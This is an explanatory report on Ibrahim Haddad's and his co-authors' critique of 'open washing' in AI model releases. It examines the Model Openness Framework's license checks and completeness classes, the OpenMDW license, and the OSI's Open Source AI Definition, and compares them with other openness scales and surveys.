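# Ibrahim Haddad's Critique of "Open Washing" in AI Model Releases

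## What Haddad objects to in AI releases called open source

Open washing means presenting an AI model as open or open source when its license, or the parts its producer withholds, mean that it is not. Ibrahim Haddad, a computer scientist, ran AI programs for several years at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux-related and many other open source projects. In 2024 he and six co-authors published the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for checking whether a model deserves the label. The label matters because companies that build products on an "open source" model assume that they may do so freely, and researchers assume that they can inspect it.

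In the Open Source Initiative's transcript of an October 2022 panel, *Open Source software started in academic circles, and AI is not different*, the moderator introduced Haddad as the Linux Foundation's vice president for AI and data programs, who led its LF AI & Data Foundation and had taken on the PyTorch Foundation a few weeks before. LF AI & Data hosts the Linux Foundation's AI and data projects, and Haddad counted 67 of them in his foreword to its 2024 annual report (2025). The PyTorch Foundation looks after PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. In *Alumnus Ibrahim Haddad on Open Source*, a 2024 interview with Raissa Batakji, Haddad said that PyTorch powers all the companies developing large language models, and that AI is "mostly open source in terms of software building blocks". His complaint concerns the models that companies make with this software.

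Haddad has since left the Linux Foundation. OpenForum Europe lists him as Head of Infotainment at Volvo Cars in an undated speaker profile for its policy summit. He had probably changed jobs by the 2026 summit, which took place on 30 January (OpenForum Europe, *The EU Open Source Policy Summit 2026*, 2026).

### What a release contains and what a license permits

To make a model, developers write code for its architecture (the layout of the neural network), collect training data, and write code to run the training. Training adjusts the weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine the model's output, until that output fits the data well. The developers also test the model and describe it, often in a research paper, a model card that sets out its intended uses and risks, and a data card that summarises the dataset. They can publish or withhold each of these components,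 and each can have its own license.

Many producers publish the weights and little else. Anyone can then download the model, run it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Such a model is open-weight, a term that covers every model with downloadable weights, whatever the license and whatever else the producer withholds. Conventional software has no close parallel. Anyone who has all the source code that programmers wrote for a program can rebuild it, but weights are produced from both code and data, and neither can be recovered from the weights alone.

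Copyright law reserves the right to copy and alter a work for its owner, so anyone else needs a license. An open source license gives everyone permission to use, inspect, change and pass on the code. It may set conditions. The widely used MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, for example, require people who pass the code on to keep the copyright notice and the license terms. But it may not restrict who uses the code or for what purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open source licenses, judges them by its ten-point Open Source Definition. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, so a license cannot allow small firms to use the code but exclude large ones. Point 6 forbids restrictions on fields of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. A ban on use in weapons research would also fail point 6, however good the reason for it.

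### The two parts of the charge

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), which Haddad co-wrote, first objects that some producers claim their models are open source while using restrictive licenses. Some of these licenses forbid users to train later models on the model's output. Others require users who meet some condition to negotiate a new license. The paper calls such material "source-available", meaning that the public can inspect or use it, but under restrictions that open source does not allow. It considers most open-washed projects source-available, and names Meta's Llama 2 license among several that do not count as open source because they restrict use.

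White and colleagues apply the test strictly. They class GPT-J, a language model that the research group EleutherAI released under Apache 2.0, as open. The BigScience project released its model BLOOM under an OpenRAIL license, which restricts use, so they class it as source-available, although an earlier graded scale of openness had classed both models as open. Elsewhere in the paper, they praise both groups as early leaders in the open development of models. So a restriction disqualifies a model whether researchers add it out of conscience or a company adds it to hold off competitors.

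Models and datasets often have no license. White and colleagues cite a count of the Hugging Face Hub, the largest site for sharing models, in which 64.67% of models and 72.13% of datasets had none. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* later reported that about half of models had no license and that custom licenses, many of which restrict use, were becoming more popular. These figures cover everything people upload, including hobby projects. They are good evidence that users often cannot tell what they may do with a model, but weaker evidence of false labelling, since a person who attaches no license may not have called the model open source either.

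The other half of the complaint is about what producers leave out. According to White and colleagues, most release only the architecture and the final weights. They usually withhold the training data and the human feedback they collected from the model's users. Their technical reports and model cards give limited information about where the training data came from and how they processed it. Outsiders often cannot reproduce the published test results. Few producers disclose whether they filter or replace the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it, but has to take the producer's word for how it was made and how well it performs. White and colleagues want producers to publish everything that went into the work: the training and test datasets, the code that processed the data and ran the training, the benchmark tests and full documentation.

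The word "open" blurs the two complaints together. A producer who calls a model open may mean that its licenses are open, that anyone can download it, that it comes with extras such as datasets, or that the material is thorough enough to be useful. White and colleagues therefore use *openness* only for licensing, and call a component open if its license places no restrictions on use. They use *completeness* for how many of the components made in developing the model the producer has released. If a producer published every dataset and script under a license that forbids commercial use, the release would be complete but not open. Publishing only the architecture and weights under open licenses would make those components open but leave the release far from complete.

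The licensing complaint is stronger than the one about missing parts. By 2024 the Open Source Definition had been the common standard for software licenses for more than two decades, and a company that bans certain uses while saying "open source" plainly contradicts it. White and colleagues concede that "open source AI" had no formally agreed definition yet, which makes it harder to call a release of weights under Apache 2.0 *falsely* labelled because parts are missing. The producer could fairly answer that no accepted rule required more. Still, "open source" has always meant that users can study and change what they receive, and weights alone make that difficult. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) reports a similar argument from open source specialists outside Haddad's circle, who say that experts cannot reproduce or analyse a model's behavior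 without the other components.

White and colleagues argue that missing information slows science, because researchers cannot check claims or build on them, and that it erodes trust in AI research. They also describe developers who fine-tune a model with a restrictive license and release the result under Apache 2.0, although the original terms do not allow it. Both these developers and the people who rely on the new license may face legal consequences. This legal risk is the most concrete of the harms, and it falls on people who may have acted in good faith. The paper's introduction gives no example of a particular company or laboratory misled by a false label.

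White and colleagues grant that some mislabelling is done in good faith, by developers who are confused about which license suits what. The people who wrote the open source licenses had conventional software in mind, and many developers don't know this. An open source license fits a model's architecture, which is code, but the weights are better suited to a license written for data. On this view, a developer who puts Apache 2.0 on the whole package has made a legal mistake and has not deceived anyone. White and colleagues keep "openwashing" for companies that use the word "open" loosely, and even there they quote other people's description of the practice and offer no test for telling deceit from confusion. Their framework does not need one, because it examines what a producer has released and under which licenses, not the producer's intentions.

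### Haddad's own definitions

Haddad's fullest statement under his own name is a blog post for LF AI & Data, which he signed as the foundation's General Manager. In it, he defines an "open source AI model" as one that includes the architecture in source code, the weights, and information about the training data. The licenses on these components must let any recipient use, study, copy, modify, distribute and sell them without restriction, in original or modified form. An "open science AI model" meets these requirements and also includes licenses to the source code, training data, configuration files, research and documentation needed to reproduce a similar model without restriction.

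The post very probably dates from 25 October 2024. The LF AI & Data annual report lists "Embracing the Future of AI with Open Source and Open Science Models" among its top five posts of the year, with a link that carries that date, and the title fits the post's subject. Haddad also describes the OSI as still working on its own definition of open source AI, which it released on 28 October, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Release of the Industry’s First Open Source AI Definition* (2024). He describes his own effort as narrower than the OSI's and as extending the framework. He expected community model projects within LF AI & Data to meet the first definition.

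The post repeats the framework paper's licensing complaint in full. "Without restriction" rules out bans on certain uses or customers, so a model with either kind of ban could not be an open source AI model in Haddad's sense. Haddad is more lenient about missing parts than the paper's rhetoric would suggest. A producer can withhold the training data and training code and still have an open source AI model, provided that the architecture, the weights and some information about the data are released under the right licenses. The release would not, however, qualify as open *science*. Haddad does not specify how much information about the data is enough, which is an important omission. A paragraph that mentions "publicly available web text" and a full list of sources are both information about the data, but only the list would help an auditor much.

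The post's tone also differs from the paper's. Haddad argues that definitions should be fixed because people who understand "open source" differently bring mismatched expectations to shared work, and he invites readers to send comments. He accuses no one, and he does not use the term "open washing" or name Meta.

### Who made the accusation

The accusation of open washing appears in texts that Haddad co-wrote or did not sign. The framework paper has seven authors, and the corresponding author is Matt White, also of the Linux Foundation. The sharpest sentence, which warns that the open-washing trend "threatens to undermine the very premise of openness", comes from "The MOF in a Nutshell", an unsigned page on the LF AI & Data website. Haddad ran LF AI & Data, but that is not enough to attribute the sentence to him.

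The press made the same distinction. OODA Loop's *Openwashing* reproduces part of a New York Times article that quotes the warning and credits it to the Linux Foundation, which had issued it "last month". Slashdot's *'Openwashing'* dates the article to May 2024, so the warning was public by April, when LF AI & Data introduced the framework on its blog. A few sentences after the quotation, the Times adds that Meta labels Llama 2 and Llama 3 open source while restricting their use. The journalists drew that connection themselves, as the warning LF AI & Data published names no company as an offender.

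Haddad came closest to making the two-part charge on his own in June 2024, when he opened the Linux Foundation's AI_dev conference in Paris. The Open Source Initiative's *Highlights from AI_dev Paris* summarises the challenges he listed for open source AI, including restrictions such as acceptable use policies, the use of software licenses on things that are not software, a poor understanding of what licenses imply for models, and the incomplete release of components. These cover all the substance of the paper's complaint under the neutral heading of "challenges". LF AI & Data's write-up of a talk he gave in July 2024, the abstract in Techstrong TV's *The Future Will be Open* (2024) and the interview with Batakji do not use the term "open washing" or mention Meta. No statement has turned up in which Haddad, speaking for himself, uses the term or accuses Meta of the practice, though recordings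 of his talks may include remarks that the summaries omit.

Others have made that accusation outright. ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* reports that critics accused Meta of open washing for sponsoring a study of the benefits of open source AI by the Linux Foundation, Haddad's former employer.

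## Checking the license on each part of a release

The first three of the seven steps in White and colleagues' procedure deal with licenses. The person checking a release, usually its producer, starts by listing every artifact used to make the model, with its name, location, version and license. They then match each artifact to one of 17 standard components. Several files may belong to one component, and a single document, such as a model card that includes the test results, may cover more than one. Next, they compare each component's license with a list that White and colleagues provide.

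The acceptable licenses differ for code, data and documentation. Code needs an OSI-approved license. The preferred license for most data is CDLA-Permissive-2.0, which the Linux Foundation wrote for sharing datasets. The preferred license for documentation is CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author.

| Type | Components | Licenses |
|---|---|---|
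| Code | Model architecture; data preprocessing code; training, validation and testing code; inference code, which runs the finished model; evaluation code; supporting libraries and tools | OSI-approved |
| Data: weights | Final weights; intermediate weights saved during training | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; OSI-approved and permissive open data licenses accepted |
| Data: tests and metadata | Evaluation data; model metadata | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; CC-BY-4.0 and permissive open data licenses accepted |
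| Data: datasets | Training, validation and test datasets | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0 preferred; any license or none accepted |
| Documentation | Technical report; research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other permissive open content licenses accepted |
| Data or code | Sample model outputs | No license |

Suppose a laboratory releases its weights and architecture under Apache 2.0, its documents under CC-BY-4.0, and its inference code under a license that forbids commercial use. Only the inference code fails the license check. The laboratory can drop that code and have the rest of the release classified, though perhaps in a lower class. It could not do the same if the weights had the non-commercial license, because even the lowest class requires weights.

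### Why weights may need a different license from code

Many producers put one software license on the whole release. White and colleagues class weights as data, and they object that most permissive software licenses don't mention data or address the right to modify and redistribute weights. They imagine a producer who releases weights under such a license, waits until many people depend on the model, and then demands royalties. They call this "a legal gray area that remains untested".

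To demand royalties, though, the producer would need to own some right in the weights, and it is doubtful that copyright provides one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that copyright requires a human author, so weights are less likely than source code to qualify, although no court has settled the point. Cailean Osborne, who co-wrote the framework, states in the lecture slides *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (2025) that weights cannot be copyrighted or patented. But in August 2026 a participant in an OSI license review wrote that nobody yet knows what legal regime, if any, might protect models (quoted in Colagioia, *For Approval*, 2026).

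The royalty scenario therefore looks somewhat far-fetched, especially since a court might hold producers to the permission they appeared to give. Still, mentioning weights in the license takes no extra effort and removes the doubt. The same uncertainty weakens restrictive licenses. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a ban on certain uses probably binds only those who agreed to it as a contract.

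White and colleagues do not require everything their argument implies. They recommend a data license for weights but require only some kind of open license, so Apache 2.0 and MIT both pass. Under a stricter rule, many well-known releases would have failed, including the model they present as an example of openness.

### GPT-J, BLOOM and the case for restrictions

GPT-J's Apache 2.0 license passes the check, although it is not the preferred choice for weights. BLOOM fails because of its OpenRAIL license, regardless of what else BigScience published. White and colleagues compare only the licenses at this point and do not examine GPT-J's other components.

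OpenRAIL belongs to a family of "responsible AI licenses", which let people use, modify and share a model, even commercially, but ban uses that the licensor considers harmful, such as surveillance or generating misinformation. Chae and colleagues argue for such restrictions because developers can't control what people do with weights once they are public, and some people may use them to threaten public security. A developer can use a model card to warn of this danger, but not to forbid any use. An acceptable use policy, which lists banned uses, is generally enforceable only if the license incorporates it.

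A developer also can't limit how a model is used simply by publishing a separate policy alongside an open source license. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights and sets out all the conditions for passing the material on, which Chae and colleagues argue leaves no room for further limits on use. They point to Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which carry Apache 2.0 alongside a usage policy meant to restrict them. They want licenses written for open-weight models, with the use policy built in.

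White and colleagues respond mainly by limiting the scope of their framework. They exclude AI safety, which they say other methods handle better, and refuse to classify any release whose license adds restrictions or acceptable use terms. They acknowledge that an open model can still be biased or unsafe, but argue that openness lets outsiders find such problems. This is a sound answer on labelling, and the two sides agree there. Chae and colleagues also say that open source licenses cannot contain use restrictions, and they call the models they discuss "open-weight". Choosing OpenRAIL for BLOOM may have been reasonable, but it would not have entitled BigScience to call the model open source.

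Outside audits are a weaker answer to a developer who wants to prevent harm, because they do not stop anyone from misusing a model. It is doubtful that license restrictions do either. Chae and colleagues concede that US courts have been sceptical of terms that users never clearly saw, and that developers often cannot practically detect misuse of a model that others run. Restrictions also tend to disappear as models spread. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular Hugging Face models into about 136,000 software repositories. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's permissive license dropped restrictions that the model's license had imposed. Licenses written for machine learning, which often restrict use, survived this step in only 0.4% of cases. These figures may overstate violations, since many of the applications probably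 download the model when they run and do not redistribute it. But they suggest that few application developers pay much attention to the restrictions.

### Relicensed and unlicensed models

Restrictions are similarly lost when developers relabel a fine-tuned model as Apache 2.0, and here the legal problem is clearer. A company that relies on the label may unknowingly use the model in a way the base model's license bans. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the new label does not help the company because people cannot pass on rights they do not have. It gives the example of models trained using Llama and released under Apache 2.0.

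In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that licenses drift from restrictive, commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licenses require derivatives to stay open). They called this counter-intuitive, because one would expect a fine-tuned model to inherit its parent's restrictions. This drift is consistent with the practice that White and colleagues describe, though it does not prove that any particular developer broke a license.

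The framework's check would not reliably catch the error. In the third step, the checker asks whether each component has an acceptable license, and an Apache 2.0 label on the weights passes whether or not the developer had the right to attach it. White and colleagues provide a field for recording the original model, but they include no step for comparing that model's license with the new one, and they list model provenance as out of scope. Anyone who relies on the check for a fine-tuned model would also need to look up the base model's license.

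The other common error is to treat a model with no license as free to use. If copyright protects the material, users need a license. A user could argue that copyright does not cover the weights, but the law on this is unsettled, and the code and documents in the release would still be protected.

Even a license label may not be enough. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 Hugging Face models labelled with one of three permissive licenses (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). Of these, 95.8% did not include the full license text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Jewitt and colleagues argue that without these documents the permission is legally ambiguous and later users may be unable to meet its conditions. Most of these producers presumably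 meant to give permission, so this is better described as careless paperwork than as open washing. Still, a checker should read the license file rather than rely on the tag on the model's page.

Estimates of how many models have no license at all depend heavily on the sample. The count that White and colleagues cited in 2024 is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Gabriel Toscano, the Open Source Initiative's open source AI fellow, analysed about 20,000 models found by searching for the word "open". RedMonk made the largest recent count.

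| Survey | Models counted | Share with no license |
|---|---|---|
| Count cited by White and colleagues, 2024 | Hugging Face Hub | 64.67% |
| Open Source Initiative, October 2025 | About 20,000 found by searching for "open" | Nearly 60% |
| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face | 15% |
| RedMonk, May 2026 | About 2.9 million, nearly all of Hugging Face | Almost 70% |

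Missing licenses are thus mostly a problem among little-used models, and a missing license is not in itself a false claim of openness. Toscano's sample is the closest to a measure of false claims, because each model in it had some connection with the word "open", but Toscano acknowledged that the search also returned models that did not belong in the sample.

Restrictive licenses are better evidence for the charge of open washing, but they are in the minority. RedMonk found that more than two thirds of the licensed models had an OSI-approved license. Among the 500 most downloaded models, Chae and colleagues counted 61.4% under permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, and 17.8% under custom licenses with use restrictions. The custom licenses matter more than their share suggests because some of them cover models from large developers such as Meta and DeepSeek.

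### The exception for training data

White and colleagues contradict themselves about training data. Their license table accepts datasets under any license or none, their definition of the dataset component allows copyrighted data, and their description of the top class allows unlicensed data. Yet when discussing the framework's limitations, they write that it "requires data to be open using an open license". Given the other three passages, that sentence is more likely a mistake than a rule. In slides from 2025, Osborne lists CDLA-Permissive-2.0 as the preferred license for datasets but does not say whether others are acceptable.

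If the table is right, a release can reach the top class even though its users have no permission to copy the training data or train another model on it. They could inspect the data, which is valuable to an auditor, but White and colleagues elsewhere call this source-available. The exception is practical, because much training data belongs to people other than the producer, who therefore cannot license it. Michael Dolan, the Linux Foundation's senior vice president for legal and strategic programs, told TechTarget in *A legal minefield* that developers often use data they cannot share, so a strict rule would in effect prevent open distribution.

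In the same article, Richard Fontana, a lawyer who specialises in open source, says there are strong arguments that training data is the AI equivalent of source code. If so, the exception covers the component where an open license matters most. White and colleagues could have defended the exception as a compromise, but they do not discuss its drawbacks.

### OpenMDW, one license for a whole release

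Checking licenses part by part is also a lot of work. Osborne notes that producers must find a suitable license for each artifact and keep license files in several places. Most users do not understand what the licenses imply and may not notice when one changes. Dolan reports that researchers who wanted to adopt the framework asked for a single license.

In 2025 the Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation released a license called OpenMDW, for "Open Model, Data and Weights". It permits people to "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", which can include the architecture, weights, code, data and documents. The permission covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, which fills the gap that White and colleagues saw in software licenses. Anyone who redistributes the materials must keep the license text and existing notices, and anyone who sues, claiming that the materials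 infringe a patent, loses the license. Version 1.1, released in May 2026, applies the same penalty to copyright lawsuits. The license places no restrictions on the model's output. It states that people accept its terms by using the rights it grants. Osborne explains that the license includes this wording because ordinary software licenses rely on copyright, which weights probably don't have.

If the producer made everything in the release, the third step only requires checking a single file, but the first two steps are still necessary. According to PyTorch's announcement, OpenMDW applies only to what the producer distributes under it, and material from elsewhere keeps its own license. A developer who fine-tunes a restricted model cannot use OpenMDW to remove the restrictions, and a producer cannot use it to license other people's training data. The license makes users responsible for clearing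 any rights that others hold. It also doesn't ensure that a release is complete, since a producer can apply it to the weights and publish nothing else.

In their 2024 framework, White and colleagues require an OSI-approved license for code. The Linux Foundation submitted OpenMDW 1.1 for approval only on 13 August 2026 (Dolan, *For Approval*, 2026), and the OSI had not yet decided when Open Source For You reported on the review that month. On a strict reading of the framework, code under OpenMDW therefore fails the check until the OSI approves the license, although Osborne's slides describe the license as compatible with the framework for every component.

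Dolan affirmed that OpenMDW meets the Open Source Definition, but some reviewers had doubts about its wording. Shuji (2026), in *For Approval*, thought users could read the clause on clearing other people's rights as a condition of the license, and proposed a sentence to rule that out. Duan (2026), in *For Approval*, worried about the text databases that a model searches when it answers, which contain verbatim copies of the original sentences. Duan thought the license would probably count these databases as part of the model materials. Fontana, whom Dolan quotes in a reply, argued that the OSI should judge OpenMDW as an ordinary software license and not create a looser standard for AI.

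Adoption of OpenMDW is growing but depends heavily on NVIDIA. In an August 2026 census, the license's own project, OpenMDW (2026), counted 48 groups of models under the license from 12 publishers, and 30 of the groups were NVIDIA's. Other adopters include the AI companies Arcee AI and Poolside. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families, but NVIDIA's own list still shows one of them, the robotics family Isaac GR00T, under other licenses. The project also found a model from the Chinese institute BAAI that had the OpenMDW text in its files, though its page had at times named a different license.

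## Rating how much of a model has been released

Once the licenses pass, the checker moves to the fourth of White and colleagues' seven steps and compares the openly licensed components with the lists for three classes. The release goes into the highest class whose list it completes. Class III is the lowest. Under *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (LF AI & Data, 2024), each higher class keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more.

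| Class | Components it adds | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card | Use, change and pass on the model; fine-tune it; build a product on it |
| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Study how the training worked; check the benchmark results; make the model run more efficiently |
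| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate weights | Audit the whole development; build a similar model; explore the data |

Two more components, sample outputs and model metadata, are optional.

A company that wants to adapt a model and sell the result needs little beyond what Class III includes. But it has to trust the producer's test results, because the class includes neither the test code nor the test data. The data card may also contain little useful information, because the specification recommends what it should cover, such as how the producer collected the data, but requires none of it.

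With a Class II release, users can rerun the tests and read the training code. LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell* says this class includes "key datasets", but the only data on the class's list is for evaluation, and the training data can stay private. The documents also differ on whether supporting libraries are required. Arnaud Le Hors of IBM, who co-wrote the framework, marks them as optional in his conference slides (Le Hors (2025)), but the specification's table lists them with the required components. The specification's text suggests a sensible way to reconcile the two, since it says that most libraries already have their own licenses but that producers must release any libraries they wrote themselves.

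Class I adds the training data, the code used to clean it, and weights and log files saved at key stages of training. An auditor who finds a bias in the model's answers can then look for its source in the training data. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model, so auditing is the more practical benefit for most of them.

### A pass mark for licenses and grades for completeness

White and colleagues warn readers not to treat the classes as degrees of openness. In slides published by SciLifeLab (2025), Osborne likewise calls openness a "binary property" of each artifact, meaning that its license is either open or not. If any component required for Class III has a restrictive license, the release gets no class. Releases that pass are graded only on completeness, so a Class I model is more complete than a Class III model, but its weights are no more open.

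A hypothetical laboratory releases every required Class III component, plus its inference code, evaluation code and evaluation data, all under open licenses. It withholds its training code and a library it wrote for loading data. The release is Class III, because Class II requires both of the missing components. If the laboratory then publishes them, the release moves up to Class II. If it later puts out a new version with the same files but bans military use in the license for the weights, that version has no class.

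| Hypothetical release | Openly licensed components, out of 17 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and custom library withheld | 9 | III |
| Both released | 11 | II |
| Both released, use restriction on the weights | 10 | None |

A simple count of open components would rank the last version above the first, but the framework ranks it below. The better order depends on the user. A defence contractor can't use the restricted weights, whatever else the laboratory publishes. A researcher studying how the laboratory trained the model would learn more from the restricted version, which includes the training code.

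Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Openness Index that works more like the count. It adds up points for the components, to a maximum of 18, and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. Because the points are added together, good documentation can make up for a restrictive license. White and colleagues consider classes more meaningful than a calculated index because classes guide producers towards the essential components. But a class hides some progress. The hypothetical laboratory got no credit for its inference code, evaluation code and evaluation data until it released the last two Class II components.

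White and colleagues do not keep strictly to their own distinction. Elsewhere they write of "increasing degrees of openness" and say that their online tool generates an "openness score", so a reader could understandably take the classes for a scale of openness.

The two definitions in Haddad's post for LF AI & Data do not quite match the classes. His "open source AI model" is close to Class III but requires less, since it omits evaluation results and a model card. His "open science AI model" is stricter than Class I on data because it requires training data that others can reuse without restriction, while Class I allows datasets under any license or none. Haddad calls the definitions an extension of the framework but doesn't mention this difference.

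### The Model Openness Tool

LF AI & Data released a beta version of the Model Openness Tool (MOT), a website that applies the framework, in June 2024 at the Paris conference. For each component, the user picks a license from a menu or leaves the field blank if the producer has not released the component. The site then works out the model's class and shows which components have valid licenses, which have invalid ones and which are missing. Users can add the result to a public catalogue. Producers can copy a badge to display with the model's files, and they also get a machine-readable file that records the location and license of each open component.

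No central authority classifies the models. White and colleagues rely on producers to be honest and on others to dispute false entries. Each model's page in the catalogue lets people report corrections or updates.

White and colleagues expect damage to a producer's reputation to discourage false entries. It probably discourages well-known producers from making false claims that are easy to check, since anyone can open a license file or notice that a promised dataset is missing. But an obscure uploader has little reputation to lose, and some false claims are very hard to detect. If a producer publishes most of its training data and claims to have published all of it, outsiders can't detect the omission by inspecting the weights.

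Reputation also deters false claims only if someone objects loudly enough. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) found that mainstream media repeated Meta's "open source" claims for its Llama models almost without exception. If a doubtful label on a famous model attracts so little criticism, a wrong entry in a specialist catalogue is unlikely to do much harm to its producer's reputation. White and colleagues tell people who spot a false claim to notify the organisation that hosts the project, but they don't say who must rule on the dispute. An independent check before the site issues a badge would be a better safeguard than reputation alone, at least for Class I, where omissions are hardest to spot.

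### The OSI's yes-or-no test

Under the OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), released in October 2024, a system either qualifies as open source AI or does not, with no grades in between. To qualify, the producer must release the weights and the code, but may withhold the training data if it supplies detailed "data information". Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller quote this rule in Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). The producer must describe all the training data completely, including data it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. It must also list the data that is publicly available or that other parties can supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

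A working group of volunteer model developers advised the OSI that they did not need the data itself to modify a system. The OSI also argued that producers cannot share many datasets, for example because of privacy, and that requiring open data would exclude systems that are otherwise shareable. Advocates of open data replied that the definition was a form of open washing, because it implies that AI can be open when its data is not. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for rating music-generating models, reports the same complaint.

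Tarkowski and Keller call the OSI's choice pragmatic, but they argue that training datasets are the closest thing an AI system has to source code and would have preferred to reserve "open source" for systems with open data. The OSI's case is convincing for medical records, which a producer may have no right to publish. It is weaker for data that a producer could share but prefers to keep from competitors, which the rule also allows it to withhold. Even so, the charge of open washing seems too harsh, because a complete description of the data is far more than most producers provide.

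Tarkowski and Keller suggest that tiers of openness would be the easiest way to settle the dispute. They point to the Model Openness Framework, which requires the datasets only in its top class, Class I. The framework would only partly satisfy advocates of open data, because Class I lets producers publish data that nobody else may reuse.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) built a checklist for its definition from the framework's components. Passing doesn't depend only on reaching a certain class, although the OSI's description of its requirements as "a bar overlayed on the MOF range of classes" suggests that it does. The checklist requires the data preprocessing code, which the framework requires only in Class I, and makes evaluation results and the model card optional, which even Class III requires. The hypothetical laboratory's Class II release would fail the OSI's test because it lacks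 the preprocessing code. Another producer that published no evaluation results could pass the test but wouldn't qualify for any class in White and colleagues' framework. The OSI cautions that the checklist is a learning tool, not a manual for evaluating systems.

### Scales and surveys without a pass mark

The scale that White and colleagues contrast with their own comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

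1. Fully closed, with nothing available outside the developer.
2. Gradual or staged release, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
3. Hosted access, in which people use the model through the developer's own interface.
4. Cloud-based or API access, in which they can also send requests from their own programs.
5. Downloadable, with some components, such as the training data, withheld.
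6. Fully open, with every component available to download.

Solaiman wanted to help developers weigh the risk of misuse against the concentration of power in a few companies. For that purpose, who can obtain a model matters more than what its license says. This is why Solaiman's scale counts BLOOM as fully open, alongside GPT-J, while White and colleagues give BLOOM no class. Neither result is a mistake, because the two schemes measure different things. *Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper from Hugging Face, argues that even the level of release does not show who can use a system, because people also need computing resources and technical skill. The Model Openness Framework has the same limitation, since a Class I model may be too large for most potential users to run.

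Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University, rated 40 text generators and 6 image generators in much more detail, using 14 dimensions covering the availability of components, documentation, and access and licensing. They scored each system as open (1 point), partial (half a point) or closed (0 points) on each dimension, and linked every judgement to public evidence. They weighted the dimensions equally for simplicity when adding up the points, but noted that other weights would suit other purposes.

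The results support White and colleagues' complaint about missing parts. For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, producers shared the weights and little else. Models from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Cohere and Mistral ranked low. Producers rarely shared or disclosed their training and fine-tuning data, and blog posts and company preprints had largely replaced peer-reviewed papers. The most open text generators came from smaller or non-corporate groups: OLMo Instruct from the research institute AllenAI, BigScience's BloomZ (a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions) and LLM360's AmberChat. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out for openness. The survey covers systems that call themselves open, so it doesn't measure how common such claims are among models in general.

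This approach and the framework's treat BloomZ very differently. BloomZ came near the top of the survey, but White and colleagues' rule on licenses would deny it any class because the license on its weights restricts harmful uses. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one of the two researchers proposed that BloomZ's license should count towards openness, or at least not necessarily against it. The disagreement is about what "open" means, so better measurement would not resolve it. White and colleagues have the better case because the word has an established legal meaning in software, though someone choosing a model to study would learn more from the survey.

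Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) have since turned the survey into the European Open Source AI Index, which they introduced with 15 features instead of 14. In the version of 27 August 2026, BLOOMZ was third, behind YuLan-Mini and the Swiss model Apertus, in a list that appears to run from most to least open.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, backs a broader framework that also has no pass mark. It grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts at Columbia University, and was published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. Mark Surman, one of its authors, explains in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that it treats openness as a gradient, deliberately prescribes no correct level, and describes parts such as data, code, weights and documentation separately. It also covers the system around the model, including safeguards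 and moderation, which affect how dangerous the model is in use. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, its authors include people from the OSI, which suggests that some supporters of a yes-or-no definition also see a use for finer description. Regulators can use the framework to describe releases precisely, but not to determine whether a company has used "open source" falsely.

### Grades or a single threshold

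Grades may make partial releases look respectable. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe how multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé adopted the fair trade label for coffee and diluted its standards, and they fear that companies will do the same to open source by putting an open license on the weights alone. They do not make this objection to the Model Openness Framework, whose dimensions they find similar to their own, but it could also apply there. Class III requires only the architecture and some documents in addition to the weights, so a producer can withhold all its training code and data and still display a badge with the words "Open Model".

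White and colleagues could reply that users can see from a model's class what is missing, and that the higher classes give producers a reason to release more. They say that Class III lacks what users need to confirm all of a producer's claims. Partial releases are also useful. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models themselves. It found that members knew well which parts producers had left out, but judged releases by what they could do with them, especially with the weights.

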